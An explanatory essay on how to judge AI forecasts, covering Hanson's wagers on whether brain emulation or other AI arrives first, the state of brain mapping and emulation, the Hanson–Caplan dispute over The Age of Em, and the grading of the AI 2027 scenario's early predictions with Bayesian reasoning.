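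### Which questions settle first

The results so far come from an unrepresentative set of questions. Most have short horizons, which suit benchmarks because a company can publish a score the day it releases a model, while statistics on work and employment take months or years to appear. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail but might soon manage, and replace them once models do well. Many benchmark questions are therefore about tests that models are about to pass.

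Timing also distorts the record. A claim that something will happen by a deadline can come true early but usually can't fail until the deadline passes, as with the PredictionBook forecasts. Before then, nearly all the settled claims are successes, so someone who checks only those may conclude that even perfectly calibrated forecasters badly underestimated AI.

Several of the cases above could be settled early only if AI did well. Barnett and Besiroglu could concede their 2030 bet in 2023, but they could not have won it before 2030. The tournament's Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it settled in 2025 only because AI succeeded. If AI had failed again, the superforecasters' caution would not yet have been vindicated. GPT-5.2's programming score likewise showed almost at once that the 14% forecast was too low, whereas a forecast that was too high could not have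 been proved wrong until the end of 2026.

Scoring every question on a date fixed in advance, whatever the outcome, avoids selection bias. The 2025 survey did this, and its benchmark forecasts showed little overall bias, which suggests that selection explains some of the apparent underestimation. It can't explain all of it, because Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts also had fixed dates, and the superforecasters in his experiment gave forecasts that were too low two years in a row.

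The tournament's next group of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. He could affirm it at any time, which would favor the experts' forecast, but a result favoring the superforecasters can't come before 2030.

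## Wagers on brain emulation against other routes to AI

People can forecast that AGI will exist by 2033 without predicting how it will be built. Robin Hanson has bet on the method more than once, because the world described in *The Age of Em* depends on emulations arriving before any other human-level AI. His bets have no deadline and settle when machines overtake people.

### Hanson against Fox

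On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson announced an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox about the first kind of AGI to dominate humans. Hanson wins if it is closely based on emulations of human brains, and Fox wins if it isn't. The loser will owe the value at that time of $3,000 invested in a fund of large US companies on the day of the bet, so neither man gives up a normal return by waiting. At 7% a year, the stake would be about $23,000 after 30 years and $88,000 after 50.

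The bet settles when machines with at least human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson and Fox will then compare how much of the machines' computing power is controlled by emulations and how much by other AGI. Because they chose to count hardware rather than minds or output, if an emulation needs a thousand times as many chips as an equally capable AI, it will count as much as a thousand such AIs.

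The terms also convert human brains into an equivalent amount of computing power, which could delay settlement until long after the first AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10,000 chips per brain, eight billion brains equal 80 trillion chips. The essay expects the world's AI hardware to equal 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, up from 40 million a year earlier. At that growth rate, AI hardware would take about 15 more years to match human brains, or about seven if each brain equals a thousandth as many chips. The essay's estimates are rough, and many were made with an AI model's help, but Hanson and Fox gave no figure for a brain's computing power.

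The bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for example if nobody can tell which machines are human-level or which devices control which. In August, the two men added a test for "emulation-based". They will decide the bet by whether the winning machines are closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to the general algorithms that appeared in AI journals at the time of the bet. Language models would presumably count for Fox, since they run on published general algorithms, even though they learn from human writing.

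Because the bet pays only after machines dominate, a dollar should be worth about the same to either Hanson or Fox if he wins. The exception is an AGI that kills everyone, which would leave Fox right but unable to collect. If Fox expected a fifth of his wins to end that way, he would need to be 56% sure of winning, rather than 50%, to break even.

### Copying a mind or building one

Hanson argues that systems such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes accumulate many details that fit the details of their surroundings. The more such details a system has, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricate such systems known, and the economy has adapted to it in turn. He therefore expects new kinds of mind that can inherit most of this detail wholesale to have a strong advantage.

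Someone could accept that argument and still bet on Fox. Language models learn much of what people know from text, without anyone scanning a brain. They learn it imperfectly, but an employer who wants accounts checked may not need software that has an accountant's personal memories.

Daniel Eth, who has published on emulation, thinks copying is also harder than it sounds. In comments on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a play-money market that Harlan Stewart created on Manifold, Eth draws on an essay by Steve Byrnes to argue that neurons probably affect one another through many "side channels", because they evolved and weren't designed to be understood. An emulation has to reproduce every channel that matters. For emulation to come first, researchers would have to check every part of their copy before anyone used the same knowledge to build a simpler AI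 inspired by the brain. Eth puts the chance of that at about 3%.

Learning makes the problem worse. The LessWrong essay points out that most emulation work so far leaves out the slow changes in connections by which a brain learns. An emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, and an em that couldn't learn would be of little use to the employers in Hanson's scenario. To copy the rules of learning, researchers would like to watch individual connections for days, but the imaging methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in copying these rules could matter, since antidepressants and lost sleep both change how people learn or respond emotionally.

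The best reason to give emulation better odds is that more money could speed it up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. According to the essay, spending on that scale would bring emulation much closer, but is unlikely to happen before AGI arrives. Hanson's bet also looked better when his informal survey of AI researchers suggested that AI needed at least two more centuries of work, which would have given emulation plenty of time to catch up.

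### Offers at 100:1

Hanson asked who else would take a side, at what odds and for how much. In a later discussion on his blog, a commenter offered to bet that other AI would come first, risking $1,000 to win $10, if he and Hanson could agree on what an em is. The commenter asked whether an emulated firefighter would still be an em if it no longer felt pain, feared death, slept or took an interest in anything but fires.

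A reply in the discussion, apparently Hanson's, said that it would, because anything that starts as a working simulation of a particular brain remains an em even after substantial changes. The test in the Fox bet depends instead on how closely the system resembles a human brain. Both rules give the same answer for the firefighter, who is still far closer to a human brain than to an algorithm from a journal, but they might give different answers after a thousand more rounds of editing.

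The commenter complained that he never got an answer, and the $10 bet seems to have gone no further. His 100:1 odds were generous. He would break even if emulation had about a 1% chance of coming first, and would lose about $20 on average if Eth's 3% is right. Another sceptic would have let Hanson win if wiring from a scanned human brain made any contribution to the first AGI. That person doubted that either outcome would come in their lifetimes and planned to ask a daughter to inherit the bet.

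Matthew Barnett, who made the bet on seven AI milestones, also has a bet with Hanson. It is triggered if US labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls below 10%. The rate is now a little over 60%. It is public, so this trigger is simpler to check than one that depends on the computing power of a brain. But people who lose their jobs to machines still count as participants while they look for work, and participation could also collapse because people became rich enough to stop working. The bettors still have to decide whether emulations or other AI caused the fall.

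Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance in October 2024. That forecast is two years old, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so there is little reason to think it was too low. At 3%, fair odds would be about 32:1, and Hanson would lose an average of 94 cents per dollar staked at even odds.

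### Which comes first, and when

Suppose emulation has a small chance e of arriving in any given year, other AGI has a small chance a, and neither chance changes. Emulation then comes first with probability

e/(e + a).

Bets on whether brain emulation or another form of AGI will arrive first let people who disagree about dates find out whether they also disagree about the route. For example, one person might give emulation a 0.15% chance of arriving each year and other AGI 5%, while another might give them 0.015% and 0.5%. The first expects to wait about 20 years for one of them to arrive and the second about 200, but both would put the chance of emulation coming first at 2.9%, so they would accept the same bets on the order.

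In practice, the yearly chances will change, so the two questions get mixed up again. Eth gives about a 1% chance that emulation comes first by 2053, and very roughly a 60% chance that other AGI arrives by then. The other 2 percentage points of his 3% chance that emulation comes first fall after 2053. Assuming one or the other eventually arrives, emulation has a less than 2% chance of being first if the first arrival is by 2053, and about a 5% chance if it is later. Someone who gives Hanson good odds may therefore just expect AI to take a long time, without knowing anything special about brains.

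Stewart tries to isolate emulation by making his market apply only if no other human-level AI exists before 2053. In December 2025, the market price implied a 38% chance that someone would scan a human brain and run a convincing emulation by then. Eth's figures imply about 2.5% (1% divided by the 40% chance of no AGI). But the market is tiny, and a trader who agreed with Eth would have little reason to correct the price, because she would have to tie up mana until 2053 with a 60% chance that AGI would cancel the bet.

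The long wait is a bigger drawback. The Fox bet has no result for either man to learn from as long as people control most of the computing power, and both could die before it is settled. Hanson told one prospective opponent that he was willing to let a bet end when either of them died, or to commit their descendants to it, but a forecaster can't learn from a result that comes after his death.

### What has happened so far

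Forecasters can measure progress towards emulation more often, by tracking how much of an animal's wiring researchers have mapped, what it costs to map a cubic millimetre, and how well a model predicts what the animal's neurons or body will do. The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Max Schons led the team behind the 2025 report.

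| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete for about ten worms | One with 136 neurons crawls towards a smell |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Complete for a male's central nervous system and a female's brain | Whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
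| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons, mostly unproofread | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

Brain mapping has a history of failed and surprising forecasts. The biologist Gerry Rubin, quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, recalled that when he arrived in 1971, a Cambridge laboratory had already bought a giant computer to map the worm. Its researchers took about two years to realise that the machine was far too weak, then traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers and published the map in 1986. For the male fruit fly, AI did most of the tracing and filled in the gaps between slabs of tissue.

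Google's researchers counted 125 million connections in the finished map of the male fly, while the newspaper reports more than 300 million. The counts may be based on different definitions of a connection, so a bet on the number would have to specify one.

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. A mouse brain is about 500 mm³, so the total is $14–43 million per cubic millimetre. Schons now thinks a project could map one in about five years for $100 million, or $200,000 per cubic millimetre. He attributes the drop to a gel that swells tissue until its connections are visible under ordinary microscopes, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that reduces proofreading about eightyfold.

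No one has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price, and elsewhere in the same essay Schons puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Imaging is also slow. The LessWrong essay describes a leading version of the swelling method that imaged 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so mapping one would cost about $240 billion even at $200,000 per cubic millimetre.

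The best-tested model of a whole brain is the 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which uses identical settings for every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, such as which neurons would respond to sugar, although Shiu also co-wrote that report. The result is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied circuits, and the modellers had set that number using the feeding circuit. The figure is also hard to judge without a baseline, because if most of the neurons tested did nothing, a model that always predicted no response would have scored well.

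Eon Systems built its virtual fly on this model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the model's wiring and number of contacts come from a real fly, another program predicted the chemical type of each connection, and the modellers assumed the rest. The Decoder noted in March that Eon had not released the part that connects the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the fly's walking came from the brain.

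A good model of a worm's neural activity may need a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that predicted neural activity well for about 20 time steps. By extrapolation, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### What researchers expect

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, in three to eight years, if someone invests about $100 million. He expects a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, but says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the fish, but the two forecasts aren't independent because the institute's expert, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the report with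 Schons. Neither source gives a probability, so nobody can score these forecasts as they stand.

Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by about March 2028 is far more ambitious than that of a US government programme, which aims to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by the end of that year. Eon will almost certainly miss its date under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, which requires a complete and accurate wiring map.

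Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, pieced together from many people's data. If they are, Hanson would probably still win under the terms he agreed with Fox, because a generic emulation is much closer to a brain than to an ordinary algorithm. But it wouldn't meet the rule in the firefighter discussion, which requires an emulation to start from a particular person's brain.

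### Two claims for 2031

A claim about mapping could read:

> By 31 December 2031, researchers will have published a wiring map of one mouse's whole brain that includes at least 90% of its neurons, and made the data public. Outside experts will check 50 of those neurons, chosen at random, and find at least 90% of their connections correct. If nobody completes the check by the end of 2032, the claim is void.

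The sample is small because proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and 50 would take one person about a year. A probability of around 20% seems reasonable. Schons thinks five years would be enough, but the US programme plans to have only the infrastructure for a full map ready by 2033.

A true result would show that mapping had become cheap enough for a mammal and would suggest that a human map depended mainly on funding. It would be little evidence on whether anyone could emulate the mouse's brain, because researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still can't emulate a worm. A false result would be weak evidence against human emulation, since it might only mean that nobody had paid for the microscopes.

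A claim about models could read:

> By 31 December 2031, a published model based on a fruit fly's wiring map will have predicted how neurons across the brain respond when experimenters stimulate 100 types of neuron chosen at random. The model must be public before the experiments. Its predictions must match the measured responses at least half as closely as one fly's responses match another's, and more closely than predictions from the same model with its connections shuffled. If nobody runs the test, the claim is false.

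Choosing at random stops the modellers from relying on the feeding circuit. Comparing the model with a second fly sets a fair standard, because even genetically identical flies behave differently. The shuffled version shows whether the model's performance depends on the measured wiring.

If the claim came true, it would support Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that low-level facts about a brain are enough to reproduce what it does. It would also weaken Eth's objection about side channels, at least for spans of a few seconds. The model could pass without being able to learn, so a pass would not show whether an emulated person could keep a job or remain the same person. A failure would fit Eth's view, but it might also mean modellers still lacked the recordings needed to set each neuron's properties.

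Neither result would change the odds on Hanson's bets much. Suppose emulation has a 3% chance of coming first, and the chance of a mouse map by 2031 is 40% if emulation will come first and 20% if it won't. A map by then would raise Hanson's chance to about 6%, and the lack of one would lower it to just over 2%. A successful fly model might help him even less, since AI companies could use whatever they learned from it about brains.

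## What short-range results say about long-range scenarios

Bets on whether emulation or other AI comes first don't test most of *The Age of Em*. Hanson spends far more of the book on how ems would work, live and organise themselves than on whether they will arrive, and none of his claims about em society can be checked by 2031. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it describes 2025, which is already over. Readers of either work have to decide how far to trust the distant parts of its scenario, given how the near parts or similar scenarios turned out.

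### Why detail lowers probability

Adding a detail to a story can't raise the chance that all of it comes true. A future with cheap ems in giant cities can't be more likely than a future with cheap ems, because the first is a case of the second. If ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. But few readers need all ten. The chance that at least eight come true is about 93%, and eight would still give a very good picture of the future.

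Claims in a real scenario usually share a cause, which changes both figures. Suppose all ten claims depend on a technology that has an 85% chance of becoming cheap. If it does, each claim has a 99% chance of coming true, and if it doesn't, each has a 39% chance. Each claim still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten come true rises to 77%. The chance that at least eight come true falls to 85%, because about six of the ten usually fail if the technology stays expensive. A scenario built on one assumption is therefore more likely than a list of unrelated claims to be either completely right or badly wrong.

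A detailed scenario can also be useful if people read it conditionally. Someone who gives emulation a 3% chance of coming first can still accept that em wages would fall close to the cost of hardware if it did. But nobody can score such a claim unless its condition comes true, so if ems never arrive, Hanson's claims about em wages will count neither for nor against his forecasting record.

### What would count as "usefully informed"?

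Hanson put the share of future situations he would usefully inform at 30% or more if his key assumptions hold, and at 10% or more in any case. Let a be the probability that the assumptions hold and u the share of situations the analysis informs if they fail. If both of Hanson's figures are exact,

0.3a + u(1 − a) = 0.1.

Daniel Eth estimates a 3% chance that emulation comes first. If a is 3%, u has to be about 9%. Someone who shares Eth's view can therefore accept Hanson's 10% only if they believe the book is fairly informative about futures without ems.

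Hanson's argument about wages might hold even for AI that wasn't scanned from a brain, because an employer could copy any AI that does a person's job. His discussion of romance among brain emulations (ems) would be less useful for such AI. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, expects little practical difference between ems and other AI because he thinks employers would copy only robot-like people. He calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives.

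Neither figure comes with a rule for deciding whether it was right. "Future situations" could mean possible futures, but only one of those will happen, and a single outcome can't show whether 30% was right. It could also mean the many situations within the future that does happen, in which case people living among ems could list a thousand of them and check the figure.

Judging whether Hanson's book is useful also requires a comparison. One test would be to give half of a group of economists the book and the other half an ordinary economics textbook, then ask everyone to forecast wages, working hours and city sizes in the em economy before the figures came out. The book would count as useful on a question if its readers scored better on it than the textbook readers.

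Another of Hanson's standards is whether his claims follow from the consensus of academic research, given his assumptions. Critics can apply this standard before any em exists. It can show whether he reasoned well, but not whether the world will turn out as he describes.

### Kahn, Wiener and Watkins

Hanson defends long-range forecasting partly by pointing to some old successes, which Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, predicted population accurately. According to a 2002 assessment that Hanson cites, the book was 80% correct on computers and communication and 50% correct on other technology. Hanson also cites a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later.

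Alexander replies that all of Hanson's examples except Watkins's looked only 10 to 30 years ahead. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because someone who extended the trends of 1967 might have done nearly as well on computers.

Watkins is the closest precedent, and Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat right. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world and telephones that could call anywhere. He also expected peas as large as beets, the eradication of all animals and insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander was sometimes generous. For example, he credited Watkins with predicting that better medical care would make Americans two inches taller, although Watkins put life expectancy at 50 in the same sentence.

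Eight of Watkins's 28 predictions is 29%, almost the share that Hanson hopes to inform if his assumptions hold. Watkins therefore nearly meets Hanson's standard, if "somewhat right" is enough. But a reader in 1900 could not have known which eight predictions to believe. Someone who planned for worldwide telephones and giant peas with equal confidence would have gained much less than 29% suggests.

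Alexander also sees a shared cause behind some of these errors. Watkins predicted that the three letters would disappear because he assumed people would get rid of inefficient ones. Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards efficient institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades. If competition is weaker than he thinks, or people keep old habits as they have kept the letter C, many of his claims will fail together.

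### Five random pages

Caplan made a similar complaint about a different assumption. In a list of ten criticisms on Econlib, he pointed out that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people, and asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics content to serve without complaint. He added there in 2016 that if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. He ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy among social scientists given the same task, but at the 99th for number of forecasts.

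Hanson thought most of his book didn't depend on how docile ems were, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. A random number generator picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. Caplan concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Hanson's Predictions*, he agreed that firms could copy their most productive teams whole and that few humans could compete with ems for wages. But he rejected the idea that copies of one person would form clans, because robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams. He also denied that humans' share of wealth would shrink, because he expected ems to own nothing.

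Hanson redid the count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Caplan had quoted 23 passages, and Hanson set four aside: two that he thought Caplan had misread, one where they differed over the word "participate", and one that Caplan couldn't judge. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19 and accepted seven. He called three of those seven "Very vague, but ok", so the last row of the table gives another possible count.

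| Way of counting | Wrong | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Hanson's count, without objections based on robot-like ems | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Giving no credit for vague claims | 15 of 19 | 79% |

The gap between Hanson's 63% and Caplan's 80% could therefore come almost entirely from how they treated vague claims. If a hostile reader judged Hanson 63% wrong, he would still be 37% right, more than the 30% he promised.

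The second row is more informative. Half of the disagreements come from one premise, so counting them as six separate errors overstates what the audit found. The five pages audited show how much depends on what ems would be like, but they are too few to measure the book's accuracy closely.

Hanson and Caplan both accept that competition would favour the most productive ems, but they disagree about which ems those would be. Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research claiming that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan replies that modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit. He thinks the fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

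In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that scanning destroys the brain, so unless the first people scanned were killed against their will, they would have to expect decent treatment as ems. This is a good argument about the first volunteers, but it is weaker for later copies, because their owners could start treating them differently. Hanson has more evidence about productivity, but all of it comes from workers their employers couldn't copy, edit or delete.

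### A $10,000 survey

Caplan believes that most people wouldn't see ems as human and that the law therefore wouldn't protect them. Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a similar question. In an existing survey, people had rated various characters on their capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure, and a robot scored very low. Hanson bet that if researchers repeated the survey with expressive fictional robots, like those in *Westworld*, people would see them as creatures to avoid hurting.

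A survey could settle the proposed bet within months, a great advantage over most claims about ems. Caplan declined it on Econlib, saying that he gave little weight to any one academic paper on such a strange topic and saw little connection between the survey and how humans would treat ems. He also argued that people's survey answers may not predict their behavior, just as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. A reader pointed out that doubting the paper was a reason to accept the bet, since a biased result should not reappear in a careful replication.

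Caplan's last objection is his best. The survey would settle the bet clearly, but a win for Hanson would show only how people feel about television characters, and employers in the em economy would have a financial reason to feel differently.

Caplan instead offered to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States wouldn't extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AI. Hanson would pay at the start, and Caplan would pay him if either event happened while both were alive. These claims are closer to their real disagreement, but Hanson doesn't expect ems for perhaps a century, so he could be right about how people would treat ems and still lose the bet.

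Caplan later suggested a smaller bet of up to $500, at even odds, that an em added to the survey would score below 0.6 out of 1 for experience (Econlib 2017). A fetus scores about 0.5, and many people want to protect fetuses. If the em scored 0.55, Caplan would win this bet, but Hanson could argue that he had won his own bet. The two never agreed on terms.

Caplan and Hanson's dispute about growth may get a better test from a bet that neither of them designed. Caplan called a monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects bottlenecks such as zoning and scarce natural resources to prevent it, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. The same bottlenecks would slow an economy run by other AI. If AI raises US GDP per capita by 15% within a year before the end of 2033, as MacAskill's side has bet, Caplan's argument will look much weaker. That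 growth would still be far below Hanson's figure, because doubling every month multiplies output about 4,000-fold in a year. Ordinary growth until 2033 would support Caplan only weakly, since AI might still be unable to replace most workers.

### "AI 2027" at 65% of its own speed

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), he and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

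A pace figure compares how long the scenario and reality took to reach the same point. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after the story begins. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure reality moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's speed. To turn a pace m into a date, let s be the scenario's start and D the date it gives for an event. The event is then due at

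s + (D − s)/m.

In the scenario, which starts in April 2025, AI takes over coding around the beginning of 2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. At 0.65 times that pace, AI takes over coding at the end of 2027 and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

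The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the flawed programming benchmark, the scenario predicted that AI scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The race between companies was also closer than expected. *AI 2027* gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months, and its authors now estimate zero to two months. The average leaves out this miss, although much of the later story depends on decisions inside a single leading company.

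Some of the grades depend on choices that outsiders could reasonably make differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that AI scored 80% on the same benchmark in August 2025 and 82% in September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from tests in which a model makes several attempts and submits the best one. Grading is harder for the testing organisation METR's measure of the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

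The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The paper's preferred estimate is 58 to 66%, which comes from averaging by category so that computing power doesn't count seven times. This is probably the right method, though it makes the predictions look less accurate.

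### From 65% to 75%

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90% and used 75% for its calculations. At that pace, a fully automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group defines this as AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

If the pace was 65% up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to mid-2026, it must have been about 90% in the first half of 2026. But the two grades aren't fully comparable, because the second leaves out some old predictions. One was about SWE-bench Verified, and dropping it raises the average. The group also dropped predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on pace, and this probably lowers the average.

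The group thought the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and its account of mid-2026 less accurate. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading American company also has enough security to keep out organised criminals and rogue employees, a level the group doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached.

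In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes *AI 2027*'s picture of what AI can do, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of real task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. That is a short period, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Still, Naam's measure is closer than a benchmark score to what AI would have to do for the scenario to come true.

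Other critics reject the later part of the scenario, however well its early predictions scored. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian summary of coverage in the Guardian, Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said AI would need far more practical skill to cope with the real world, and that inertia slows deep social change. Checking predictions about 2025 could hardly test either objection.

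The pace method makes a scenario hard to refute. If progress were at 10% of the predicted pace, the formula would just move the automated coder's arrival to 2042. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that events may be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no rule for telling when this has happened. A reader could set one in advance, for instance by abandoning the scenario if its average pace fell below 30% or if two of its major events failed to occur.

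### The scenario that came before

Some of the trust in *AI 2027* comes from the success of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. *AI 2027* credits the earlier story with foreseeing models that reason step by step, broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* also acknowledges the story got many things wrong. For example, Kokotajlo has since said AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

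This is better evidence than Hanson's precedents, because the same person used a similar method on the same subject over a full five years. But nobody appears to have graded the whole story claim by claim against a baseline, and other people who followed AI closely in 2021 might have written something similar if asked. The scenario also became known partly because it turned out well. The best of twenty such stories would look impressive even if all twenty writers were guessing.

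*What 2026 Looks Like* stops before AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond, which became *AI 2027* four years later, and that scenario depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. His record from 2021 to 2026 shows that he is good at seeing where existing trends lead, but predicting the speed of AI self-improvement is a different skill.

### Updating on an early sign

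Bayes' rule shows how far an early result should move someone. Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 30% chance of being broadly right. She picks an indicator that has a 60% chance of appearing if the scenario is right and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the scenario is right and the indicator appears is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the chance that it is wrong and the indicator appears anyway is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the indicator appears, her probability should rise to

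0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 56%.

If it doesn't appear, her probability should fall to 18%.

Her starting probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The indicator is three times as likely if the scenario is right as if it's wrong, so seeing it multiplies her odds by three, to 9 to 7, or about 56%. How informative an indicator is depends on this factor, called the likelihood ratio. Suppose another prediction has a 95% chance of coming true if the scenario is right and 85% if it's wrong. Its success would raise her probability from 30% to only 32%.

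Many early predictions in *AI 2027* are weak evidence for its long-range scenario, even if they come true. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it. Accurate benchmark forecasts may also be weak evidence, because someone who doubts that AI will soon transform the world can still expect the same scores.

Suppose a second indicator appears with the same 60% and 20%. If it were independent of the first, the reader could multiply her odds by three again, raising her probability to 79%, and a third such indicator would raise it to 92%. But the indicators might be an AI company's revenue and its valuation. Investors look at revenue, so once revenue has risen, a higher valuation is likely whether or not the scenario is right. If that likelihood is 90% when the scenario is right and 80% when it is wrong, her probability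 should rise from 56% to only 59%.

Multiplying by three each time would count the same evidence twice. The seven predictions about computing power in *AI 2027* also risk being double-counted, because a single decision to build more data centres could make most of them come true.

### Steps that rest on other assumptions

A long-range scenario can remain unlikely even if every early prediction comes true. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that current trends in AI will continue through 2026 and, if they do, a 20% chance that AI will then speed up its own development enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. She then gives the whole scenario a 10% chance. If the early predictions all come true and she becomes certain that the trends continued, that chance rises to 20%. More successes of the same kind can't raise it further, because they aren't evidence about the second step.

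One wrong assumption can also make a forecast wrong when its other parts are accurate. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander on Ajeya Cotra's model, which forecast transformative AI from trends in computing. Cotra closely predicted how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computing about 30% more effective each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effectiveness by less than four and the second by 243. According to Alexander, this error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the whole estimate wrong. Someone who checked only spending and hardware prices would have concluded that the model was accurate.

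In *AI 2027*, the counterpart to Cotra's algorithms is how much AI speeds up AI research, and measurements of this vary widely. One METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was four times as fast, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of two in the AI Futures Project's August update. He expects the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months, and thinks a speed-up of about 20 would amount to an automated coder.

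On those figures, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of four gives September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. Even if everyone accepts the doubling rate, uncertainty about the starting speed-up, the indicator that matters most for the later story, can move the date by 20 months.

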